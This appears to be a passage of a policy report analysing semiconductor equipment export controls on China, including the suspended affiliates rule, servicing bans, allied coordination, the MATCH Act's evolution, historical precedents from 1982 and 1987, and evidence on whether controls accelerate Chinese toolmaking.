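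BIS has since shifted its focus to other areas. Its latest major rule, from November 2026, deals mainly with AI chips in data centres and the design and manufacture of advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Subsidiaries and the suspended affiliates rule

The Entity List names organisations one by one, and until 2025 it did not cover a listed company's subsidiaries unless BIS had listed them too. After BIS listed SMIC, Applied kept shipping to SMIC affiliates that were not listed. BIS mentioned these shipments in its order but brought no charges over them. When subsidiaries are not covered automatically, a listed company can avoid the controls by creating a new one, which BIS then has to find and list.

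In September 2025 BIS published a rule to close the gap by extending the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together own at least 50 per cent. A fab owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would therefore be covered. The rule also applies down a chain of ownership, so if SMIC owned half of one company, and that company owned half of a second, both would need licences.

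The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless BIS acts again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between Washington and Beijing. As of early December 2026, sellers still do not have to apply a listed company's restrictions to its unlisted subsidiaries, though other rules may apply to the sale.

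Even in force, the rule would miss many of the buyers that worry Congress. SwaySure and PST, which the House committee links to Huawei, belong on paper to a Shenzhen city investment company, so the rule would cover them only if BIS listed that owner. Companies that share a parent would also escape if the parent was not listed. The rule would make it harder to evade the controls through a new subsidiary, but a company can also control a fab through contracts or friendly officials without owning it.

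The suspension also weakens the rule as a deterrent, because Chinese companies now know that Washington will trade it away. It also gives them time to install tools. A fab that does so through an unlisted subsidiary during the truce keeps the tools if the rule comes back, although it may then struggle to get them repaired.

### What a ban on servicing would do

Governments can use servicing to keep some control over machines already in China, because the machines need spare parts and skilled repairs for as long as they run. American toolmakers cannot service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The MATCH Act would extend this ban to them, through either allied law or American action.

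BIS already treats some repair requests as warning signs. Its December 2024 guidance tells sellers to investigate before they service a machine that someone has altered for more advanced work, or before they help a new customer with equipment designed for a company that is now on the Entity List. BIS also confirmed that a software key that unlocks a controlled machine is also controlled. If the key needs renewing, a supplier could disable the machine by refusing to renew it, without sending an engineer or withholding parts.

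Supporters of a full ban expect it to work quickly. ChinaTalk reports that some unnamed experts think the affected tools would all stop working within a year. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. The best-known precedent is Fujian Jinhua, which halted operations within months of losing its American engineers. But Jinhua was still installing its equipment, so its failure is better evidence of how hard it is to start a fab without the toolmakers than of how hard it is to keep one running.

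ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop. Most of the service engineers are Chinese people whom ASML and Tokyo Electron hired locally, and many work for subcontractors. If the foreign firms left, Chinese fabs could hire the same engineers at higher pay. Parts would be harder to replace, but unauthorised suppliers are common in the industry, and Chinese etching and deposition tools are nearly good enough to replace some foreign ones.

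The American restrictions offer a rough test of whether a tool stops working within a year of losing its maker's support. SMIC has been on the Entity List since December 2020, and the ban on American support for advanced Chinese fabs dates from October 2022. If tools did stop that quickly, SMIC should have been in serious trouble by the end of 2023. Four years after the ban, it is still making advanced chips and has improved its process, and many of the machines it bought from Applied remain in use, according to BIS's order.

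The test is imperfect because Applied requested hundreds of licences for SMIC up to 2023, and some of those BIS approved may have been for parts. SMIC's unlisted affiliates could buy parts too, and its older fabs faced looser rules than its advanced ones. Still, the claim that every tool would stop within a year looks wrong for etching, deposition and ion implantation.

Lithography has had no such test, because ASML has continued to service many of its scanners in China. According to ChinaTalk, losing these scanners could end advanced Chinese chipmaking for some years. Immersion scanners need a new laser from time to time, and it usually comes from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply a substitute. It is unclear whether the bill would stop Cymer and Gigaphoton from delivering lasers to a fab that ASML could no longer visit.

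A Chinese fab could also strip some scanners for parts to repair others. China bought about 170 immersion scanners between 2022 and 2024. If a quarter of them kept running at about 3,500 wafers a month each, the rate estimated earlier for the NXT:1980Di, they could still do the immersion lithography for nearly 150,000 wafers of 7-nanometre chips a month. Beijing could protect its AI chips by letting fabs for older chips run short first, and much of the ban's effect would then fall on chips for cars and appliances.

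That calculation holds only if the surviving scanners stay accurate. Without ASML's calibration, their overlay would probably get worse, so a servicing ban might lead to more spoiled chips rather than idle machines. The ban would probably reduce China's output of advanced chips within a year or two, but nobody has published the failure rates and stocks of spare parts needed to estimate by how much.

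Allied toolmakers would lose money too, though less than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that servicing tools in China provides up to 25 per cent of an allied company's total income. But ASML's service and upgrade sales worldwide were 25 per cent of its revenue in 2025. If China accounted for one-third of those sales, as it did of ASML's total revenue, servicing there brought in about 8 per cent of the company's revenue. Chinese fabs would also have time to prepare, since the bill gives allies 150 days to change their rules, and spare lasers are much easier to stockpile than scanners.

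## Whether the supplier countries act together

Matheny and Flynn recommended controlling tools partly because so few countries make them. Their argument holds only if the supplier countries refuse the same sales, a premise neither author stated. When only one country makes a machine, its government decides who gets it, but if three countries make it, a Chinese fab that one government turns away can try the other two.

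### Two suppliers of the same machine

Suppose countries A and B each have one firm that makes etchers, and the machines are equally good. Chinese fabs buy 50 a year from each firm at $10 million each. If one firm stops selling, the other can expand and take its orders.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | China gets none; A and B each lose $500 million | China gets 100; A loses $500 million and B gains it |
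| A sells | China gets 100; B loses $500 million and A gains it | China gets 100; nothing changes |

If country A alone bans sales of etchers to China, the ban costs its firm half a billion dollars a year, and China still gets as many etchers as before because country B's firm supplies them. The extra sales also give B's firm more money to spend on research, so A's firm may lose customers outside China.

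A's government may think it worth a lot to keep etchers out of China. Call that value V, and count a dollar of lost sales as a dollar of harm. While B is selling, A cannot get V at any price. If B refuses, A can refuse too, which is worth V minus $500 million, or it can sell and gain $500 million. It will refuse only if

V − 500 million > 500 million, so V > $1 billion a year

If both governments value the ban enough to give up the sales, a joint refusal can last, though each has to trust the other to keep to it. If one values the ban less than that, it will sell unless the other offers it something or threatens it.

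The United States values the ban more than its allies do. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Reiners (2026) writes that European governments do not share the American interest in undermining China's AI sector. Reiners thinks the EU even benefits from Chinese models, because they compete with American companies' closed models.

The example applies only to machines that can replace each other. Etching and deposition tools fit it fairly well, although a fab needs time to switch suppliers. The Dutch government can withhold EUV scanners without other countries' cooperation, so the example doesn't apply to them.

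### From the EUV refusal to the agreement of January 2023

The Dutch government licensed the export of an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer in 2018. American officials then lobbied the Dutch government for months. The licence lapsed in mid-2019 before ASML shipped the machine, and the government did not renew it. The Netherlands could block the sale without other countries' agreement because no firm elsewhere could have taken the order.

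The American rules of October 2022 covered many tools that Japanese and Dutch firms also made. The United States published them without waiting for either government, so American toolmakers faced restrictions that their foreign competitors did not. American executives complained that they would lose customers to Tokyo Electron and others, and American officials spent the next few months trying to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls.

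The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an agreement in Washington on 27 January 2023. They did not publish or formally announce it, so outsiders have had to infer its terms from the national rules that followed. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rule, presumably to give Beijing less reason to retaliate.

Japan announced its rule in March 2023, and it took effect on 23 July. It added 23 categories of equipment to the Japanese control list:

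| Type of tool | Categories |
|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 |
| Lithography | 4 |
| Cleaning | 3 |
| Etching | 3 |
| Heat treatment | 1 |
| Inspection | 1 |

Exporters need an individual licence to send these tools to most of the world, including China, but can use a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and regions. Nearly half the categories are deposition tools, many of which have American equivalents, so this rule restricted equipment that a Dutch ban on scanners would not have covered.

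The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September 2023. It covered ASML's better immersion scanners, from the NXT:2000i up, and certain deposition tools of the kind ASM International makes. ASML already had licences to ship some of the scanners until the end of the year. Chinese fabs therefore had almost 15 months after the American rule before these deliveries ended. Many of the roughly 56 immersion scanners they bought in 2023 arrived in that time.

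In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its export licensing rule to ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i lithography machines. The United States already restricted these machines for advanced Chinese fabs, so the main change was that ASML now applied for licences to the Dutch government, which took back the decision from the US government. In April 2025 the Netherlands extended its controls to more measuring and inspection equipment.

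### Four bodies of law

CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) compared the powers that allied governments have. It found that many of them have no equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule or the Entity List, though most can control some advanced chips and tools beyond what multilateral forums have agreed. In outline, the rules for chipmaking tools differ as follows:

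| | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Long national list, including some ordinary tools | EU list plus a national list since 2023 | Multilateral lists plus the 23 categories of 2023 | Mostly the lists agreed in multilateral forums |
| End users | Entity List, which can cover any goods | No equivalent list; officials can refuse individual licences | A list of foreign buyers with suspected links to weapons programmes | Extra licences for buyers with suspected links to weapons |
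| End uses | Weapons, and any goods for a fab that makes advanced chips | Weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses |
| Servicing | Broad ban on American support for advanced Chinese fabs | Licences for listed parts, software and technology, but no general ban on repairs | Much the same as the Netherlands | Much the same as the Netherlands |

The countries' lists of controlled items have converged the most. Most of the American complaints are about differences in the other three rows of the table. An American firm may need a licence to sell even a simple cleaning machine to a fab on the Entity List, but a Japanese firm can usually keep selling one from Japan, because the machine is not on the Japanese list and the fab does not make weapons.

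CSIS concluded that a lack of legal powers could not fully explain why allies had not matched the American rules, and that their willingness and capacity to enforce controls also mattered. Events in 2023 support this. Japan and the Netherlands wrote new national rules within about six months of agreeing to do so, even though the Wassenaar Arrangement had adopted nothing similar.

Countries with identical control lists can still allow different exports, because some officials are stricter than others in deciding licence applications. The American rules set out a licensing policy for each group of buyers. The Netherlands and Japan decide case by case and reveal little about individual decisions, so foreign governments can't easily tell whether they are keeping to the agreement.

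### South Korea's fabs in China

South Korea did not join the 2023 agreement, although its small toolmakers could fill some of the gaps the other three countries leave. BIS did not exempt South Korea from the December 2024 rules, so some Korean tools already need an American licence.

South Korea has more to lose from its companies' chip plants in China than from its sales of chipmaking tools. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These plants account for a large part of the two companies' output and depend on American, Japanese and Dutch machines. If the United States cut off the supply of these machines, the plants would gradually fall behind the companies' plants in Korea.

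In October 2022 Washington gave South Korea's two biggest chipmakers a one-year exemption from its export controls for their factories in China. A year later it made the exemption open-ended through the Validated End-User programme. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year, then approved shipments for 2026 under annual licences. The two companies now need American permission every year to maintain those factories. This gives Seoul a strong reason not to quarrel with Washington over toolmakers as small as Jusung or PSK.

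The same fabs also make Seoul wary of tighter controls. Beijing could retaliate against plants in China much more easily than against ASML, which is based in the Netherlands. South Korea also restricts what its companies may take to China, but mainly to protect their trade secrets. Its law on industrial technology requires government approval for some exports of memory technology, even to a Korean company's own fab abroad.

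### The $38 billion

The House Select Committee on the CCP measured what China was still buying. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, which was 39 per cent of the firms' revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. From these figures:

sales to all customers in 2024 = 38 / 0.39 = about $97 billion

sales to China in 2022 = 38 / 1.66 = about $23 billion

Sales to China grew by about $15 billion a year while all three governments were introducing controls. The committee attributed part of this growth to differences between the rules, which let foreign toolmakers supply some Chinese companies that American firms could not.

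But the total is a poor measure of that problem. Three of the five firms are American, so much of the money went to companies that already faced the strictest rules. Most of the sales were legal in all three countries, and many were to fabs that make older chips. Chinese buyers were also ordering early because they expected more restrictions. If Japan and the Netherlands had copied every American rule in 2022, China would still have spent many billions of dollars on tools. A better measure would be the value of sales by allied firms that American law would have barred an American firm from making, but the committee's totals don't show this.

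### The MATCH Act as its sponsors introduced it

The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, is an attempt to make the allies' rules as strict as the American ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), to give the bill its full name, starts with diplomacy and then sets deadlines, counted from the day it becomes law:

1. **Day 60:** American officials list the tools and the Chinese fabs that the Act covers.
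2. **Day 90:** They brief Congress on which allies have agreed to adopt the controls, and on incentives that might persuade the others.
3. **Day 150:** They certify that every allied supplier country has adopted controls with the same practical effect, or name the countries that have not. They can postpone this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
4. **After the deadline:** The United States claims jurisdiction over the listed tools from the countries it has named and bans their sale to China. It also requires a licence for servicing at covered fabs and refuses applications.
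5. **Year 5:** The Act expires.

Servicing includes remote work, software updates, training and maintenance advice. The bill exempts existing foreign-run fabs in China, which protects Samsung and SK Hynix as long as they don't sell their plants or build new ones.

An "allied supplier country" is any country that makes a covered tool or component and is not a country of concern. It does not have to be an American ally or the home of the manufacturer's headquarters. Germany would qualify if Zeiss's optics were on the list, and Malaysia, which is not an American ally, might qualify because Lam has a factory there. The officials could certify success only after all these governments had acted. If only one held out, the American controls would apply only to exports from that country.

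The Act lets an ally avoid American jurisdiction by adopting the rules itself. American officials may then lift their controls on the ally's exports, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its own controls. In the two-supplier example, B could then no longer profit by selling while A refuses. B's firm would lose the Chinese orders under either country's law, so B's government would decide only which country administers the ban.

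### How the bill changed

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and the bill's sponsor in the House, offered a softer text for a committee meeting on 22 April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gave allies 240 days instead of 150 and changed the policy of denial to a presumption of denial. In June Baumgartner put forward a similar text for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which went further:

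| | As introduced | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Longest possible delay | 240 days | 300 days |
| Applications to export | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered fabs | Needs a licence; applications denied | Needs a licence |
| Tools covered automatically | Immersion scanners, three other named types, and anything that already needs a licence for all of China | Immersion scanners and the most advanced tools on the American list |
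| Companies whose fabs are covered whatever they make | SMIC, CXMT, the flash memory maker YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, all Chinese toolmakers, and partners of any of these | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and all Chinese toolmakers |
| Certifications to Congress | No provision for secrecy | Officials may keep them confidential |

The June draft would still cover Huawei's own fabs if they made advanced chips. The larger change affects Huawei's and SMIC's partners. As introduced, the bill covered any facility belonging to a company that had a joint research agreement with a listed company, which could have included a large part of the Chinese chip industry.

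The June draft is unclear about servicing. Allies would only have to require a licence for it, so they could approve every application. But American officials would also have to certify each year that servicing applications face the same standard as export applications, which would be a presumption of denial.

Both later drafts were more specific about how the United States could enforce its claim. It could remove "existing license exemptions" for allied countries. Japan and the Netherlands have such an exemption under the December 2024 rules, so BIS could bring their toolmakers under American licensing by removing the two countries from a list of 33. The United States could also restrict what foreign firms may do with essential American components. The drafts mention deep ultraviolet light sources, which ASML gets from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. BIS would also write to the chief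 executives of foreign toolmakers to explain the penalties.

The drafts also barred the commerce secretary from using the extension in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over allied competitors.

### The defence bill

The MATCH Act's sponsors wanted to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The House passed its 2026 version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason, so both votes are weak evidence of how much support there is for controls on chipmaking tools.

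Reiners writes that the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass in the autumn until a scandal broke over AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been perhaps the most influential opponent of strict controls in Washington. In November, reports of chip smuggling through Singapore and of Huang's relationship with a former executive of a company called Megaspeed weakened his influence. American officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang told Congress that he had shared nothing sensitive. The scandal did not involve Dutch scanners, but it helped the supporters of three export-control bills, including MATCH.

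House and Senate leaders agreed to add the three bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last approval they needed came on 3 December from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Agreement still seemed uncertain on the morning of 8 December, when *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026), from a Dutch technology news site, reported that the measure might have to wait until the new year.

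The combined text came out that evening as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters, 2026) reports that it includes the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, told Reuters that the sponsors had softened the act, but that it would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy. The House could vote that same week, but as of 8 December neither chamber had voted on the combined text.

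McGuire's summary fits the June draft, but it concerns exports, and ASML also cares a great deal about servicing. The pseudonymous commentator @lithos_graphein (2026) writes in *Lithography War* that in November the Senate's version would have cut off servicing, and estimates that about 350 advanced lithography machines are at stake. The House drafts since April had asked allies only to require a licence.

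If the president signs the bill at the end of December and it keeps the June deadlines, allies will have 240 days, until late August 2027, to adopt the rules, or 300 days, until late October, with the extension. Chinese fabs could use that time to stock up, as they did in 2023. At their 2024 rate of 91 immersion scanners a year, they would buy about 60 in 240 days and 75 in 300. They would probably buy fewer, because China's share of ASML's sales has fallen since 2024.

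### Objections from allies, ASML and Beijing

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. It holds that each country should decide its own export controls and that American law should not apply to a Dutch company's sales from the Netherlands. In November Dutch members of parliament backed the government and urged it to resist, as 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports. Some called for protective measures at the European level. Dutch diplomats and members of the royal family had already lobbied against the bill in the United States, according to Reiners, and five other EU governments supported the Dutch position.

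Supplier countries also have money at stake. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. China provides about a fifth of the company's revenue this year, which at the top of its forecast would be €7.8 billion, or a little under $9 billion. The estimate therefore assumes that ASML would lose nearly all its Chinese business. A softened bill would cost it less, because it could still sell older dry scanners to many Chinese fabs. ASML calls the bill a bad idea and argues that a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking. The company would also have to break contracts to service machines it has already sold.

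European officials also fear retaliation. When Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in a dispute with Washington, European companies lost supplies too. Reiners expects that China would make an example of the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with the United States. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Beijing responded in early October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which left European carmakers short of simple chips.

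Japan has objected less publicly, but it has similar worries. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with economic retaliation if it tightened its controls on tools, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. Tokyo Electron and its smaller competitors also earn a large share of their revenue in China. In July 2026 Beijing repeated its public position that the American proposals endanger global supply chains.

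The sponsors reply that the current arrangement is unfair to American firms, which have to turn down Chinese customers that their foreign competitors can serve. The drafts describe the aim as "a level global playing field". Baumgartner told Reuters that the Act would stop the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment from being sold to China". In the bill, the sponsors address the complaint about sovereignty by giving allies time to write their own rules and withdrawing American jurisdiction once they have.

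That answer is only partly convincing, because a government that must adopt a foreign country's policy by a deadline has little left to decide. The complaint about unequal rules is well founded, since American law puts American toolmakers at a disadvantage. But fairness alone doesn't justify banning more sales, because Washington could also achieve it by loosening its own rules. The case for the stricter version depends on how dangerous advanced Chinese chips are, which the allies disagree about.

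American chip policy makes the request harder to justify in Europe. Faisal notes that the United States still allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 processors to China, case by case. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should stop selling China a machine that helps it make AI chips while an American company sells it finished ones. The defence bill partly addresses this objection by banning sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for 18 months.

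If the Act passes, Reiners expects the White House to have considerable discretion over how strictly to apply it, and points out that President Trump has tried to stay on good terms with Xi Jinping. ASML might therefore face a law that one administration barely enforces and the next enforces in full.

### The Soviet pipeline, 1982

The United States has tried to extend its export controls over allied companies before. In the early 1980s, European firms were supplying equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence. The turbines for the pipeline's compressors had an American design,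 so the order affected contracts that British, French, Italian and West German manufacturers had already signed.

The allied governments told their companies to deliver. France legally compelled the French subsidiary of the American firm Dresser to ship its compressors, and Britain used a law against foreign interference in trade to forbid several firms to comply with the embargo. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, an American-owned Dutch company, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union, ruling that the American ban did not excuse a failure to deliver. Washington barred some of the European manufacturers from receiving American goods, but Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. The allies had agreed to little more than studies of East–West trade, and the pipeline opened after only a modest delay.

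Europeans particularly resented that Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union the year before. They thought he was asking them to bear a cost he had spared American farmers. The Dutch could make a similar complaint about the H200.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987

Five years later, American pressure worked much better. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines, and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg had supplied the controllers. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to shape quieter submarine propellers. The sellers had obtained their licences by describing the machines as simpler models.

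These sales broke Japanese and Norwegian law and the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies agreed their Cold War export controls. When the affair became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japanese courts convicted two managers of the subsidiary. Japan raised the penalties for illegal exports and hired more officials to check licences, and Norway also tightened its controls. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

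The extent of the damage from the sale is disputed, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines were in use. But the allied governments had no reason to defend the companies, because the governments had accepted the rule and their own firms had lied to them.

The dispute over the MATCH Act is more like the pipeline dispute. ASML sells immersion scanners to China either with Dutch licences or under Dutch rules that don't require one, and the Dutch government has openly rejected the policy behind the bill. American pressure would probably work better against a toolmaker that secretly supplied a Chinese EUV project, because the Netherlands and Japan already control exports of that kind.

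Washington has a stronger hold over ASML than it had over the turbine makers. ASML cannot build its scanners without light sources from San Diego, and it needs American chips, software and customers for its whole business, not just its sales to China. But Intel, Micron and the TSMC plants in Arizona depend on ASML, so punishing the company by cutting off its American parts would soon harm American chipmaking.

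The EU could try to forbid European companies to comply with the MATCH Act, as Britain did with American sanctions in 1982. A 1996 European regulation, known as the blocking statute, already forbids them to comply with certain American sanctions, and the European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to it. In 2018 the EU used the statute to protect trade with Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because the American market was worth more to them. ASML would face the same choice, and about 80 per cent of its revenue comes from outside China.

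A negotiated result is more likely than a repeat of 1982, and the June draft made negotiation easier. It required American officials to consult allies on which tools to list and allowed the officials to send their certifications to Congress in confidence. The Dutch government could then refuse more licences without passing a new rule or announcing that it had given way, just as it avoided publishing what it had agreed in January 2023.

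## Whether the controls speed up China's own toolmaking

In October 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The company repeated the argument in November. If ASML is right, each refusal makes the next one less effective, because Chinese fabs will need fewer foreign machines. Matheny and Flynn expected otherwise, because they thought earlier controls had not sped up China's development.

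### How a refusal could build a rival

*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a November 2024 CSIS report by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, sets out the objection in detail. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, paid for the report.

The argument that the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking starts with how Chinese fabs choose machines. For decades Beijing had wanted fabs to buy Chinese tools, but they often bought foreign ones because those were better. American controls made foreign machines riskier. A fab that bought an American etcher in 2023 could not be sure of getting spare parts in 2025, so a slightly worse Chinese etcher began to look like the safer purchase. Each order gave the Chinese toolmaker money and, just as usefully, months of operation in a real fab, where its engineers could find faults.

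Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) cites a Deloitte China estimate that the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment was worth $55.9 billion in 2025. At that size, every ten percentage points of the market that shift from foreign to Chinese suppliers are worth about $5.6 billion a year to the Chinese firms. By comparison, the latest phase of China's main state chip fund has $47.5 billion to spend on the whole chip industry over several years.

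An investor in the memory maker YMTC told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company used Chinese equipment wherever it could, then looked to countries other than the United States, and developed a machine with a supplier if neither source had one. Companies told Reinsch and colleagues that officials were making fabs buy most of their equipment from a "white list" of Chinese firms. American Affairs counts about 2,000 companies in the supplier network Huawei has organised, and about 30 organisations working on advanced lithography.

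The report says the share of Chinese tools nearly doubled, from 21 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2023. This is harder to believe, because the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which has reason to report progress, put the share at only 25 per cent in 2024.

Fabs can also replace American machines with Japanese or European ones, and foreign toolmakers can replace American parts. One person in the industry told Reinsch and colleagues about a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American components and advertising its products as outside American jurisdiction. Some companies avoid American suppliers even where the law allows the sale, because the rules are complicated and may change. Reinsch and colleagues concluded that the United States should keep controls on machines with a single source, such as EUV scanners, but limit further unilateral controls on tools that China can make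 or buy elsewhere.

### A policy older than the controls

Gregory Allen, also at CSIS, was more sceptical. He wrote the study that put the Chinese share of tool purchases at 9.6 per cent in 2023. RAND funded it, and Reinsch reviewed a draft. Allen read Chinese policy documents and collected the accounts of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and six of their foreign competitors.

The documents show that China was trying to replace foreign tools long before Washington restricted much. A 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A 2015 roadmap for the industrial policy Made in China 2025 set targets for particular machines:

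| Target in the 2015 roadmap | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Half of process tools for 90–32 nm from Chinese firms | 2020 | Almost certainly missed; Chinese tools of all kinds had about 8% of the market in 2021 |
| Half of 90 nm lithography machines from Chinese firms | 2020 | Almost certainly missed; Chinese lithography sales were still negligible in 2024 |
| 30% of process tools for 20–14 nm from Chinese firms | 2025 | No reliable public figure |
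| Chinese production of immersion scanners | 2025 | Limited production reported by July 2026 |
| Chinese production of EUV scanners | 2030 | Prototype only |

China was already funding its toolmaking plans before the October 2022 controls. NAURA received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. Research spending by the eight Chinese firms grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021, so the 2022 controls probably did not start the boom.

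Allen also pointed to industries without controls. Washington did not restrict the machines for making silicon solar cells, yet China came to dominate both the cells and the machines. Tesla trained many of the Chinese suppliers that now serve its rivals. Selling to China can therefore help Chinese competitors too. Before October 2022, besides selling machines, toolmakers could lawfully help Chinese customers plan advanced fabs, and some did contract research for them. Chinese toolmakers could also buy American components and hire American experts.

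Allen accepts that the controls increased China's desire for its own tools, but argues that the later ones also made those tools harder to develop by cutting off foreign parts and advice. In April 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from American chips, which shocked Chinese leaders. A year later YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full-time on removing American technology. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, but controls on other companies had been enough to frighten it.

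The slower growth after 2021 fits that reply, but Allen gives a second explanation. Chinese fabs were buying foreign machines early, in case of further controls, and may have had less money left for Chinese ones. If so, Chinese toolmakers would do better once the stockpiling ended, and they seem to have done so. AMEC's revenue rose 36.6 per cent in 2025. Weiss Ratings' investment newsletter *China's Chip Industry Gets a Boost from U.S. Trade Limits* reports a further rise of 34.9 per cent in the first half of 2026.

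Allen's last argument is that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards, so sales would not protect the American lead. This thought experiment is weaker than it looks because a navy has one owner with one aim, whereas etchers are sold to dozens of fabs, many of which chose the best machine before 2018 regardless of what Beijing wanted. The dispute is largely about how long they would have kept doing so without the controls.

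Allen's claim about the present may be better supported. YMTC began its campaign because it feared future controls, and Washington cannot remove that fear by relaxing a rule it could reimpose. American policy can still affect how fast Chinese toolmakers improve, but probably not whether China wants them to.

### What China would have done without controls

Settling the argument would require knowing how many Chinese-made tools Chinese fabs would have bought without US export controls. None of the main economic studies isolates this number for chipmaking tools, though several measure something close to it.

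Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, come nearest to observing the missing alternative. They studied a 2007 American rule on goods that the Chinese military might use. The first draft covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them after a review. The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones:

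| Change relative to the comparison group | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Suppliers' patent applications related to controlled goods | +361% |

The last row covers Chinese companies that already sold the controlled goods to the affected importers. They are the closest counterparts to AMEC and NAURA, and they responded most strongly. This is good evidence that controls can increase Chinese innovation.

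It is weaker evidence about scanners and etchers. The 2007 rule covered a wide mix of dual-use goods, many of them presumably easier to make. A patent application also doesn't show that a company can build a machine that runs all week in a fab. And officials chose which products to drop partly based on whether other countries sold them, so the two groups of products differed from the start.

The result was different in South Korea after Japan tightened controls in 2019 on several chipmaking materials sold there. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) found that Korean firms able to make such materials expanded production capacity and sold more, but did not increase their research spending. Firms that already have a workable product may mainly need orders, and Chinese etcher makers are closer to that position than Chinese scanner makers are.

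*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 Chinese firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent, but had no significant effect on solvency. A firm can shrink and still innovate more, and the paper cites several studies that found more research and patenting after a listing. The paper also could not determine whether listed firms had moved business into new companies, which would make the measured declines larger than the real ones.

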